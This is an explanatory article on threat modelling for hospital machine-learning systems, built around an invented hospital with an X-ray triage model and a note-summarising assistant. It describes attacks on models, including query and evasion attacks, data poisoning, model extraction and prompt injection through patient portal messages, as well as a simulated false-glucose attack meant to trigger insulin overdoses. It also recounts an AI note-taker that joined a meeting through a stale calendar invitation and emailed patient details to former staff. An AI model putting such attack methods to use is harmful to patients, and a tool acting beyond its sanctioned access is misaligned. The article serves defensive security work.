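# Threat models for machine-learning systems in healthcare: software vulnerabilities, query attacks and how to rank them

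## Clinical machine-learning systems and what a threat model contains

A threat model is a written account of what a defender is protecting, from whom, how an attacker could reach it, and which attacks the defender will address. Engineers write threat models for all sorts of software. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data instead of a programmer's instructions, gives an attacker some extra routes. Someone can tamper with the examples, or try inputs on the finished model until one produces a wrong answer. Hospitals run machine-learning models on the same networks as their patient records and imaging archives, where ordinary break-ins also happen, so a threat model for a clinical system has to cover both break-ins and attacks on the model.

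### What hospitals use machine learning for

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, distinguish predictive, generative and agentic systems. A predictive model takes a fixed kind of data and returns a number or a label, such as the chance that an inpatient will develop sepsis. A generative model produces new content, which in hospitals mostly means text from a large language model, such as draft notes, letters and summaries. An agent is a language model with access to other software, so it can carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a free appointment and booking it. One product may combine all three.

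The most detailed count of clinical machine-learning use is in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analyses a survey of 2,203 US hospitals that ran from April to October 2025. Of these hospitals, 81% used AI in some form, 77% used generative AI (up from 32% a year earlier) and 69% used predictive AI. The most common use was software that drafts a clinical note from a recording of the consultation, at 73%, followed by risk scores for inpatients, at 70%. AI helped interpret medical images in 55% of hospitals, suggested billing codes from the chart in 45%, and summarised charts for nurses handing over a shift in 33%. Hospitals with any AI reported about nine of the sixteen uses on the survey's list, so a security team that can name only one or two models in its hospital has probably missed some.

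Surveys from 2026 measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% of health systems use at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, but the figure comes from a market-research firm's poll of executives at only 120 systems. Among individual doctors, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, 28% used AI to generate chart summaries and 17% used it to assist diagnosis. Its headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offered. By November, more than half of US physicians said they used AI daily, according to a survey by the vendor Doximity reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture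 in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026).

Agents are harder to count. When the research firm KLAS questioned more than 3,000 people in healthcare organisations for a 2025 report, just one organisation said it was using agentic AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*. Vendors have moved quickly since. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-written software in healthcare, notes that Oracle Health gave its clinical agent the ability to create orders in February 2026, and that Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic health records (EHRs), announced a tool in March that lets any staff member set up an agent without writing code. In October, Epic added a way for its agents to fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications, as Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. A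 defender can learn from these announcements what hospitals can now switch on, but not how many have done so. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, found that early deployments were concentrated in administrative work and that most of the agents they catalogued had no peer-reviewed evaluation.

### The parts of a deployed system

The running example is an invented 400-bed hospital with two machine-learning systems. One is a chest X-ray triage model that runs on the hospital's own server and moves suspicious films up the radiologists' reading list. The other is a language-model assistant that summarises patient notes and runs on its vendor's computers.

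An X-ray passes through six parts on its way to a decision.

1. **Data source.** The X-ray machine sends the image to the PACS, the hospital's imaging archive, which forwards a copy to the triage server. The image travels as DICOM, the file format and network protocol for medical images.
2. **Preprocessing code.** A program opens the file, reads the patient and image details in its header, and rescales the pixels to the size and brightness range that the model expects.
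3. **Model file.** This holds the model's parameters, typically millions of numbers that training has fixed.
4. **Serving software.** It loads the model file, accepts requests, runs the calculation and returns a score.
5. **User interface.** Here that is the reading list, with flagged films at the top.
6. **Clinician.** A radiologist opens the film and reports on it.

Real installations look much like this, often with more companies involved. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes a hospital where the triage model came from Lunit and reached the hospital's systems through a connecting platform from DeepTek. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* covers a tool on trial in the English National Health Service that produces an extra image with the suspicious region marked, along with labels and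 a priority for urgent reading. Anyone who can view the images may be able to see this output.

A threshold, usually one number in a settings file, determines which scores raise a flag. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program* describes a public clinic in Singapore that lowered the threshold on Lunit's software from the default 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormal films. A film scoring 0.12, for example, would change from normal to abnormal under the new setting. At 0.10 the sensitivity was 93.2%, so the software still missed about 7 in every 100 abnormal films even without an attack. Anyone able to edit the threshold could make the software miss far more of them without changing the model.

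The harm a wrong result can do depends largely on how the clinician uses the output. Radiologists at the example hospital eventually read every film, so a missed flag causes a delay. In the Singapore clinic, primary care doctors could look at the AI-analysed film before the radiologist's report arrived, so a wrong result could affect treatment in the meantime.

The note assistant has the same six parts in different places. Its data source is the EHR, the hospital's main patient record system. The preprocessing code gathers a patient's notes into one block of text and sends it to the vendor, whose computers hold the model file and the serving software. The vendor sends back a summary, which a doctor reads in a panel in the EHR. The hospital never has the model file, so it cannot inspect it.

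A model is trained before it is used, and usually elsewhere. Developers collect examples, label them, and adjust the parameters until the model's outputs match the labels well enough. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) list fifteen components in a typical industrial system, most of which belong to this earlier stage (data storage, extraction, validation, labelling, training and evaluation). They also point out that live systems need regular retraining because the data drift away from what the model first learned. Where systems are retrained, the training components stay in place, and an attacker still has a chance to interfere with them.

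Altering one patient's X-ray affects one result, whereas altering the training images may affect every result from every copy of the model, at every hospital that bought it. Hospitals do not control the training data for most imaging tools. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals using AI for image interpretation got it solely from sources other than their EHR vendor. Those sources are probably mainly specialist firms, though the category includes tools that hospitals built themselves. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 55% had developed some of it themselves, although the researchers suspect that much self-developed AI consists of adapted commercial models.

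### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harm under three properties that a system ought to keep.

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. If an outsider obtains the note assistant's summaries and learns that a named patient has HIV, confidentiality is lost, and the hospital cannot make the diagnosis private again.

Integrity means that data and results are free of unauthorised changes. Suppose someone alters a chest X-ray so that a collapsed lung scores as normal. The X-ray drops to the bottom of the reading list, and the patient waits hours for a chest drain.

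Availability means the system works when people need it. If the triage server stops during a busy night, staff go back to reading films in the order they arrived, and an urgent one may wait behind forty routine ones.

*SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI by Chang, Liu and colleagues, sorts attacks on models by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. It classes membership inference and model extraction as attacks on confidentiality. In membership inference, the attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. In model extraction, the attacker builds a copy of a model from its answers. Integrity attacks include evasion, where the attacker changes an input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong result, and data poisoning, where the attacker alters training data so that the resulting model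 misbehaves. Prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will process, is also an integrity attack. Attacks on availability slow a model down, exhaust its computing resources or degrade its accuracy until nobody can use it.

Researchers have studied some of these more than others. Of the 109 papers that Chang and colleagues reviewed, about 39% dealt with evasion by altered inputs and about 7% with availability. About 36% concerned diagnosis from images and only 2% concerned disease risk prediction, although risk scores are among the most common uses in hospitals. The number of papers on an attack does not reliably indicate how often hospitals will face it.

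### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model starts with assets, the things worth protecting. Patient records and the model file are obvious assets. The order of the reading list and the model's decision threshold are easier to overlook.

The next part describes attackers, each with a goal and a set of capabilities. "Hackers" is too vague to plan against. "A criminal who wants a ransom, has bought one stolen staff password and knows nothing about machine learning" is specific enough to show which defences would get in the way. (Chang and colleagues asked 106 healthcare practitioners how realistic the usual cast of attackers seemed to them.)

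The threat model then lists the routes by which each attacker could reach an asset. Each route is a chain of steps, often through systems unrelated to AI.

Last, the defender records a decision on each threat, either to treat it with a defence or to accept it and say why. Bitton and colleagues, following a scheme from the US standards agency NIST, build their analysis from seven elements: asset, vulnerability, attacker, capability, impact, threat and attack technique. These elements cover the first three parts of the threat model in more detail. The hospital makes the decision, since it depends on the hospital's money, staff and tolerance for delay or exposure.

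Two entries for the example hospital might read as follows.

| Part | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Order of the reading list | Order of the reading list |
| Attacker | Criminal seeking a ransom, with a stolen staff password | Skilled attacker who wants one patient's film read late |
| Route | From an office computer to the triage server's settings page, then to the threshold | Altering the film's pixels between the archive and the triage server |
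| Decision | Treat: block office computers from the settings page | Accept for now, because a radiologist reads every film the same day |

The second decision is valid only as long as the reason for it remains true. If the hospital later lets the model clear normal films without a radiologist, someone has to reconsider that entry, and they will know to do so only if the reason was written down.

### What an attacker can see and change

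Much of the disagreement about how dangerous attacks on models are comes from different assumptions about the attacker's initial access and knowledge. Bitton and colleagues distinguish eleven kinds of access and treat knowledge separately. Five levels of access cover most cases for a hospital.

| Access | At the example hospital | What it gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals | An intruder copies the model file from the triage server | Can calculate which changes to an image would lower its score |
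| Scores | A user can submit test images and read the exact score for each | Can see whether each small change helped |
| Decisions only | A user can submit test images and see only whether the film was flagged | Can see only whether a change was enough |
| Control of inputs | Someone can alter films on their way to the server, or write in a patient's notes | Can put a prepared input into a real case |
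| Control of training data | An insider at the vendor edits images or labels | Can change how the finished model behaves |

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs, which may be scores or just decisions. Chang and colleagues add a grey-box case, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model or how the software prepares its images. This case matters in healthcare because hospitals buy commercial products, and an attacker may be able to find out which product a hospital uses or even obtain a copy.

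A query attack works by sending inputs to a model and learning from its outputs, and scores give the attacker more information than decisions do. Suppose the model gives image x a score s(x), and the server flags the film when s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. An attacker who can see scores makes a small change d to the image and learns the difference s(x + d) − s(x). If the score falls from 0.40 to 0.37, the change helped and the attacker can build on it. If the threshold is 0.10 and the attacker sees only the decision, both versions are flagged and the change seems to have achieved nothing. Each query then gives only a yes or no, so the attacker will usually need many more of them. A defender can therefore often make a query attack harder just by not displaying the score. Marked regions on an image may give the attacker some of that help back, as Chang and colleagues warn that attackers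 can use a model's explanations of its results to strengthen other attacks.

Querying a model does not by itself harm a patient. An attacker who has used thousands of test queries to find an image that misleads the model still has to get that image into a patient's file, which requires control of the model's inputs. Many published attacks assume the attacker has both query access and control of inputs. For each such attack, a hospital should ask who on its own network has both.

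### Flaws in software and weaknesses in what the model learned

A software vulnerability is a flaw in code or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. For example, the program that opens DICOM files on the triage server might mishandle a malformed header in a way that lets whoever sent the file run commands on the server. This attack doesn't involve the model, so the bug would be just as serious in an ordinary image viewer. The attack stops working once the supplier fixes the code and the hospital installs the update.

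Suppose every program on the server works as intended, but an attacker changes an X-ray's pixels too faintly for a radiologist to notice. The model's score for a film with an obvious tumour drops from 0.60 to 0.05. During training, the model came to rely on patterns that usually accompany disease, and the attacker has disturbed those patterns while leaving the tumour visible. Bitton and colleagues attribute weaknesses of this sort to inherent limits of the learning algorithms. Developers can retrain the model to resist some of these changes, but no patch removes the problem.

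The health sector has recognised both software flaws and attacks on models as threats for some years. *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023), a white paper from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition that advises the US government, listed evasion, data poisoning and model copying alongside "traditional software flaws". It warned that too many organisations adopting these systems were unaware of the dangers.

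An attacker can combine the two. The DICOM bug could let an intruder overwrite files on the triage server, including the model. In 2021, Bitton and colleagues criticized the usual risk-assessment tools for describing a computer by its installed software, file permissions and network connections while ignoring what its programs are for. Such a tool reports permission to overwrite a file in the same way whether the file is an old log or the model that sets the order in which a radiologist sees X-rays.

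## Mapping the system and the ways into it

To find the routes an attacker could take, a security team needs to map the system. The team lists every model in use, draws where each model's data comes from and where its results go, and marks the points where data passes between parties that deserve different levels of trust. At each point, the team asks what someone could forge, alter, leak or stop. A network diagram helps, but the team also has to ask ward staff how they work, because the diagram won't show whether they paste notes into a website.

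### Listing every model, approved or not

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) tells hospitals to begin by agreeing on what counts as AI. Someone then interviews department heads, traces where each tool runs and where it sends data, and records what would happen if it failed. The interviewer also has to look for AI inside larger products, such as a module of the EHR or the software in a scanner. An automatic update can add an AI feature to a product the hospital bought years ago, leaving no purchase order for the feature. For hospitals of 200 to 500 beds, the guide recommends a standing subcommittee with clinical, security, privacy and legal members to review AI proposals. At the example hospital, that group could also keep the list of AI tools.

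Staff also use AI tools that nobody has approved, a practice known as shadow AI. In December 2025, the information company Wolters Kluwer surveyed 518 US healthcare providers and administrators (Paone, 2026, *Survey finds use of unauthorized ‘shadow AI’ tools running rampant*). Of these, 17% had used an unauthorised AI tool and another 40% had come across one at work without using it (BenefitsPRO, 2026, *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout*). About one in ten had used such a tool for direct patient care, according to EMARKETER.

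Surveys of managers give higher figures, but they measure something else. The digital security company Imprivata surveyed 250 health security and AI strategy officials, and 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) gives the fuller wording, that this happens "at least sometimes", so the figure includes organisations where it rarely happens and does not mean that 72% of tools lack approval. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. None of these surveys shows how many unapproved tools a particular hospital has.

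Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed free-text answers from a survey of 357 Swedish physicians, conducted from December 2023 to January 2024. The physicians described using unauthorised AI tools for second opinions, rare cases, messages to patients and documentation, often to make up for gaps in hospital systems. An interviewer will probably learn more by asking "How do you write your clinic letters?" than by asking whether anyone is breaking the rules. Network logs can then show which outside AI services the hospital's computers contact, but not which ones staff use on their own phones over a mobile connection.

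An agent needs a longer entry than other tools. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes questions about which other software the agent can operate, what actions it can take, whether staff can reverse them, and how quickly a person can stop it. At the example hospital, the note assistant can read and summarize a patient's notes, but it cannot place orders, change records or send messages. If the vendor adds any of those abilities, the hospital has to revise the entry.

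### The map of the example hospital

The example hospital takes about 150 chest X-rays a day. The triage model's supplier can connect to the server from outside to fix faults and install new versions. The note assistant's vendor rents a language model run by a second company, with which the hospital has no contract.

A trust boundary lies between two parts of a system if an attacker who controls one would not automatically control the other. These are the main places where data crosses a trust boundary.

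| From and to | What passes | Why the boundary matters |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray machines to PACS | Films with patient details | Portable machines stand on open wards |
| PACS to triage server | Copies of chest films | The PACS also holds films from other hospitals |
| Triage server to reading list | Score and flag | Radiologists choose their next film from it |
| Triage supplier to triage server | Updates, new model versions, remote repairs | An outside company can change the model |
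| Patients and outside clinics to EHR | Portal messages, referral letters | People outside the hospital write text that the assistant will read |
| EHR to assistant vendor | A patient's notes | The notes leave the hospital |
| Assistant vendor to model company | The same notes, with instructions | The hospital has no contract with the recipient |
| Assistant vendor to EHR | Summary | A doctor may act on it without opening the notes |

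Both systems accept material from outside the hospital, films in one case and letters in the other, and pass it to a model without anyone checking it for signs of an attack. This similarity is easy to miss when different teams look after the two systems.

### Asking what could go wrong at each crossing

A team that only brainstorms will tend to think of the attacks it has read about. STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat, makes the search more even. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999, according to Jaal (2024) in *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems*.

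| Threat | Meaning | At the example hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A laptop poses as the PACS and sends films to the triage server |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder edits the triage threshold |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | Someone changes the threshold through a shared account, and nobody can prove who did it |
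| Information disclosure | Giving information to someone with no right to it | The assistant vendor's logs expose patients' notes |
| Denial of service | Using up the resources that a service needs | A flood of films fills the triage server's queue |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing something that an account should not allow | A user with view-only access reaches the settings page |

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (people or outside services), processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows between them. The kind of element determines which of the six STRIDE threats apply. A process can suffer all six, while a data flow can suffer only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A data store can suffer those three and repudiation. An external entity is open only to spoofing and repudiation.

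The way a team draws the machine-learning model therefore affects which threats it finds. Jaal and Bahsi (2025), in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, point out that Cagnazzo and colleagues drew the model as an external entity in a 2018 threat model of a mobile health system. Anyone applying the checklist to that diagram would never ask whether an attacker could alter or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi drew the place where models are kept as a data store, so the checklist covers both threats.

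Jaal and Bahsi mapped a design for a system that monitors patients at home. Sensors measure blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, a smartphone passes the readings to a central system at the medical institution, and a model the institution trained in-house makes predictions from them. The full diagram has two external entities, ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. They divided it with six boundaries and concentrated on the machine-learning parts, which cover preparing data, training and tuning the model, storing the finished version and checking its performance.

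They found 18 threats to these parts, ten of them conventional and eight specific to machine learning. The two kinds mix in the flow that carries patient data to the model. An attacker who alters the data in transit can carry out an evasion attack. Eavesdropping exposes patient data, but it also lets an attacker collect the model's inputs and outputs, build an imitation of the model from them, and use the imitation to prepare an evasion attack. A team that assigned eavesdropping to the network staff and evasion to the data scientists might never notice that one can lead to the other.

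Four experts from the researchers' own professional networks reviewed the results. They agreed that the threats were relevant, and suggested adding insiders, further ways of gaining privileges, and an estimate of each threat's impact. This support is modest because there were few reviewers and nobody attacked a working system. Jaal and Bahsi also assume that the institution trains its own model. They say that bought products and cloud services may face different threats, such as compromised updates or weak separation between customers who share a cloud. The example hospital has one bought product and one cloud service, so it can use the method but has to make its own list of threats.

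In his thesis, Jaal went further and argued that attacks specific to machine learning need a conventional attack first. This is often true. For example, an attacker has to get into the network to alter a film between the PACS and the triage server. But a patient can send the note assistant instructions in a portal message through the hospital's own website, without breaking in. A defender who relied on Jaal's rule would miss that route.

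The checklist needs some adapting for models. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends tampering to include contaminating the training data. It also treats elevation of privilege as getting a model to ignore its restrictions, rather than gaining an administrator's rights as in ordinary software. Teams can argue at length over which letter a threat belongs under, but the choice matters little as long as they write the threat down.

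Badly placed boundaries do more damage. Jaal and Bahsi skip flows that stay inside one boundary, assuming that both ends can trust each other. If the example hospital drew a single boundary around its whole network, it would never examine the flow from the PACS to the triage server, even though an intruder on any office computer might be able to reach that flow.

### How a weak device endangers the model behind it

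Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, looked for such routes in commercial products. By late 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 521 medical devices that use machine learning. The researchers chose 20 of them, from 13 of the 15 medical fields on the FDA's list. The sample covers hospital and home use, and includes both stand-alone software and software sold with its own hardware. It is not random, because the researchers needed products with enough public information.

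For each device, the researchers identified the type of model, or guessed it where the manufacturer gave no details, and searched for published attacks on that type. They then looked for known flaws in the cameras, monitors and other equipment that could feed the device data. Nine of the 20 devices worked with third-party equipment that had at least one known flaw. Four worked with third-party equipment in which the researchers found no known flaws, and seven used no third-party equipment, though several of those seven still relied on Bluetooth or the internet. The researchers did not attack the devices, and they stress that a published attack on a similar model does not prove that a particular device is vulnerable.

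One of the 20 was IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Its developers had assessed the security of their own software. But the photographs come from a camera whose manufacturer supplies it with a Windows 7 computer, and Windows 7 has known flaws. Malware on that computer could alter the photographs before IDx-DR received them.

Elnawawy and colleagues measured what false data could do by simulating an attack on a system that helps people with diabetes choose their insulin dose. A sensor on the body sends glucose readings over Bluetooth to a phone app. The app passes them to a model on a cloud server, which predicts the patient's glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the system recommends a dose based on the prediction. The attacker wants the model to predict high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low, so that the patient takes insulin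 they don't need, which can cause a fatal overdose.

The simulated attacker can change the sensor readings by exploiting a known Bluetooth weakness. The attacker can also use a compromised phone to read other data, such as meals and insulin doses, but cannot change them. The attacker doesn't know the model's internals or its training data. The cloud server and the insulin pump are secure, and the attack works without compromising either.

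Because the commercial app's model is secret, the researchers used a published glucose-prediction model and eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. They tested a separate model for each patient and one trained on all six. A software tool searched for false readings that would push the prediction into the high range but that a human body could still produce. The table gives the share of successful attempts for the patients most and least resistant to the attack.

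| True glucose | Level that counts as high | Most resistant patient | Least resistant patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Above 125 mg/dL, fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | Above 180 mg/dL, after a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Above 125 mg/dL, fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | Above 180 mg/dL, after a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The attack worked better against fasting patients because the false readings did not have to move as far. The models' typical (root-mean-square) error was about 18 mg/dL before the attack, and it rose for every model under attack. The researchers suspect that models for patients with a richer history were harder to fool, but they did not test this.

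The team did not break into a Bluetooth connection, and relied on earlier published work for that step. The false readings were themselves high, between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, so a high prediction was a reasonable response. A simple dosing formula would probably make the same mistake. The experiment is good evidence that the readings need protection on their way to the model, but weaker evidence that machine learning adds a danger of its own.

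An attacker with read access to the phone learns when the patient last ate and how much insulin they took, which helps the attacker invent readings that fit the patient's day and that the app will accept. This access may look like a minor privacy problem to an assessor who considers the phone alone rather than the connected system. Elnawawy and colleagues make the same point about the insulin pump. Reading its commands poses a low risk to the pump, but it lets an attacker see how the system responds to false readings and improve them.

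In the example hospital, suppose a view-only account on the reading list displays the triage model's exact scores, and the PACS accepts films from any computer on the network. A reviewer might rate a stolen password for that account as a small risk, because its holder cannot change anything. But an intruder with the password and access to the network could run a query attack by sending in altered films and reading their scores. A review that rated the two flaws separately would miss this attack.

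### Why assessing parts separately falls short

Elnawawy and colleagues argue that the usual risk assessment methods are inadequate for connected systems like these. Failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail, does not trace how a flaw in a glucose meter affects the model's prediction. DREAD, a Microsoft scheme for rating threats, has the same limitation. CVSS, the 0 to 10 severity score, gives a flaw that stops a glucose system the same rating as one that stops a web application, although only the first could kill someone. They also object that STRIDE labels every way of altering the data as tampering, without distinguishing how the attacker did it.

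The criticism of STRIDE is only partly fair. STRIDE helps people find threats and was not meant to score them, and Jaal and Bahsi included the patient's sensors and phone in their diagram without difficulty. The stronger criticism applies to assessors who examine only their own product. Elnawawy and colleagues found that over 80% of manufacturers of these devices either gave no information about their security assessment or used an inadequate method.

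*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) updates this work and shares some of its researchers. By December 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 1,016 devices, and the share with missing or inadequate assessments had fallen to just over 65%. Both percentages are based on documents manufacturers made public, so some manufacturers may have done more than they disclosed. The group examined 15 devices by hand and found that 11 were susceptible to false data through connected equipment. False data could enter MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer, through the PACS, and could reach the example hospital's triage model the same way.

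Mitra and colleagues propose that the analyst start from a standard diagram of a connected medical device and adapt it to the product. The analyst then uses questionnaires to establish which outside equipment is compatible, which communication protocols and operating systems each item uses, whether anyone checks the data, and whether electromagnetic interference could distort it. The analyst uses the answers to search a database of known vulnerabilities. This is easier for a hospital, which can inspect the meters and cameras it has, than for a manufacturer, which has to consider every one that a customer might connect.

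In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) join the threats on a map into attack trees. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below, and it shows whether the attacker needs all of the steps or only one. In their example, a healthcare assistant, an attacker can poison the model only if they have access to the training data, the model is still being retrained, and new data is weakly filtered. The example hospital never retrains its triage model, so an attacker can't poison it this way on the hospital's own server, but may be able to at the supplier. Nagaraja and Bahsi based their trees on a representative design and have yet to test them with outside experts. A follow-up on the same assistant, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), adds defences to the trees.

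### Where maps go wrong

Companies that the hospital doesn't deal with directly are easy to leave out. If a map of the note assistant ended at its vendor, it would omit the model company, which receives every note. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide tells hospitals to make vendors name the companies that supply their models, host them and process their data. Those companies belong on the map, even if checking them is a separate job.

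Test servers are a security risk because they are often left out of inventories. Suppose that when the example hospital bought its triage model, the supplier set up a second server for a trial, with a copy of the model and 2,000 real films, and nobody switched it off afterwards. No clinician uses the server, so it is missing from the list of clinical systems and nobody installs its updates. An intruder who gets in can take the films and the model file, which gives them white-box access to the model the radiologists rely on without breaking into the main server. The hospital can find such machines by scanning its network for anything that accepts DICOM files and by asking the supplier for a record of everything it installed.

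Old accounts can cause as much trouble as old machines. In September 2024 an AI note-taking tool joined an online meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital uninvited. It got in through the calendar of a physician who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation, according to *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026). The tool transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Nobody had exploited a software flaw. A map drawn from the hospital's approved systems would have missed the tool, the personal calendar and the outdated mailing list.

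Some maps stop at the model's output, but the map has to continue through the reading list to the radiologist, and on to the phone call that tells the ward about an urgent finding. At the example hospital, an intruder who can re-sort the reading list can move a film of a collapsed lung to the bottom even if the triage model flagged it correctly. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) applies STRIDE to the people who supervise an AI system and the computers they use to do it. In its example of a medical eye scan, the things to protect include the logins of the physicians who read the results and decide on treatment.

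## Deciding which attackers to plan for

A map like the example hospital's shows more ways in than a security team can defend equally well, so the team narrows the work by choosing which attackers to plan for. For each candidate, it writes down what the attacker wants, what access they start with and what further access they would need. It then asks whether the attacker could get the same thing more easily another way. For example, someone who wants money from a hospital can lock its files and demand a ransom, so they have little reason to learn how to mislead an X-ray model.

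### Motives and access

The table adapts a list of attackers from Chang and colleagues to the example hospital.

| Attacker | Motive | Starts with | Would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | A ransom, or records to sell | Nothing, or a stolen password | Control of the hospital's servers |
| Member of staff | Fraud, curiosity or a grudge | A login, patients' notes, the models' results | Nothing to read notes; extra rights to change the triage threshold |
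| Patient | Sick leave, an insurance payout, hiding a diagnosis | The patient portal | Nothing to reach the note assistant; control of the image file to reach the triage model |
| Biller or insurer | Larger payments, or fewer claims to pay | Billing codes and claims | Someone who can change notes or films |
| Vendor | Data for its own products | Notes, the model or a remote connection | Nothing |
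| Rival company | A copy of the model, or a competitor's embarrassment | Public product details | Many queries, or the model file |
| Foreign state | Intelligence, disruption, harm to a particular person | Money, skill and time | A way into the hospital or a vendor |

Staff already have access that outsiders must work to get. Chang and colleagues cite a set of US fraud cases in which prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners or other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses. One common fraud is phantom billing, or charging for a service the patient never received. It can be done with a login and a false record, without attacking a model. Fraudsters could need to attack a model if insurers began to accept its findings as proof that a treatment was necessary. Malicious insiders may also be getting more common. ITRC's *Malicious Insiders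 Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports a surge in the first half of the year, but across all sectors rather than in healthcare specifically.

Chang and colleagues think insurers may have the strongest financial motive to manipulate a model's results, but insurers have little access and would probably need a partner. For the example hospital, a dishonest insurer therefore poses much the same threat as a bribed employee, and the same defences apply.

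Researchers usually assume that a cloud provider is "honest but curious", meaning it runs the service correctly while trying to learn what it can from the data. A hospital should also plan for an intruder breaking into an honest vendor's systems, because the intruder gets all of the vendor's access. A rival company that copies the triage model mainly harms the supplier, but it might use the hospital to send queries or find the model file.

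States are the hardest attackers to judge. Former US vice-president Dick Cheney reportedly had his pacemaker's wireless function disabled in case of an attack, which suggests that a state might target a single patient. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traced most of the country's nationally significant incidents to hostile governments, but that figure also covers every sector. In Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*, John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, argues that China, Iran, North Korea and Russia directly or indirectly support the gangs that attack hospitals. If Riggi is right, a hospital often won't know whether its attacker is a criminal or a state. It can still plan for them together where both get in through stolen passwords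 and unpatched servers.

### What attackers have done to hospitals

US healthcare organisations reported 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches to the FBI in 2025, according to AHA (2026), the hospital association's news service. The total of 642 was the highest of any sector, compared with 447 for financial services. Critical manufacturing ranked first for ransomware in 2024 (AHA, 2025), with 258 incidents, so healthcare must have had fewer. Reported ransomware attacks on healthcare therefore rose by more than three-quarters in a year, although some of the rise may come from victims reporting more often.

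Riggi attributes the vast majority of these attacks to foreign, mainly Russian-speaking gangs, which expect hospitals to pay because delays endanger patients. During an attack, ambulances carrying stroke or trauma patients may have to go to a more distant hospital, and neighbouring hospitals take on the extra work. In the European Union, healthcare providers had at least 289 incidents in 2024, and ransomware caused an estimated 71% of those that disrupted care, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026).

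Less is known about imaging departments. In the same article, Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says that nobody has published data on successful attacks against radiology departments. Chen also says that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but this is hard to establish without data.

Counts of stolen records vary a lot, even for the same period. For the first half of 2026, HIPAA Journal (2026) gives ITRC's figure of 281 healthcare compromises affecting more than 11.7 million patients, and a federal figure, as of 23 July, of over 28.8 million people. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) gives 20.2 million. Sources count different things at different times, and organisations often revise their first estimates upwards. A single breach can also make up most of a year's total.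 Estimates in 24x7 (2026) show the number of people affected falling from 289 million in 2024 to 63 million in 2025, but 190 million of the 2024 total came from the attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes claims and payments.

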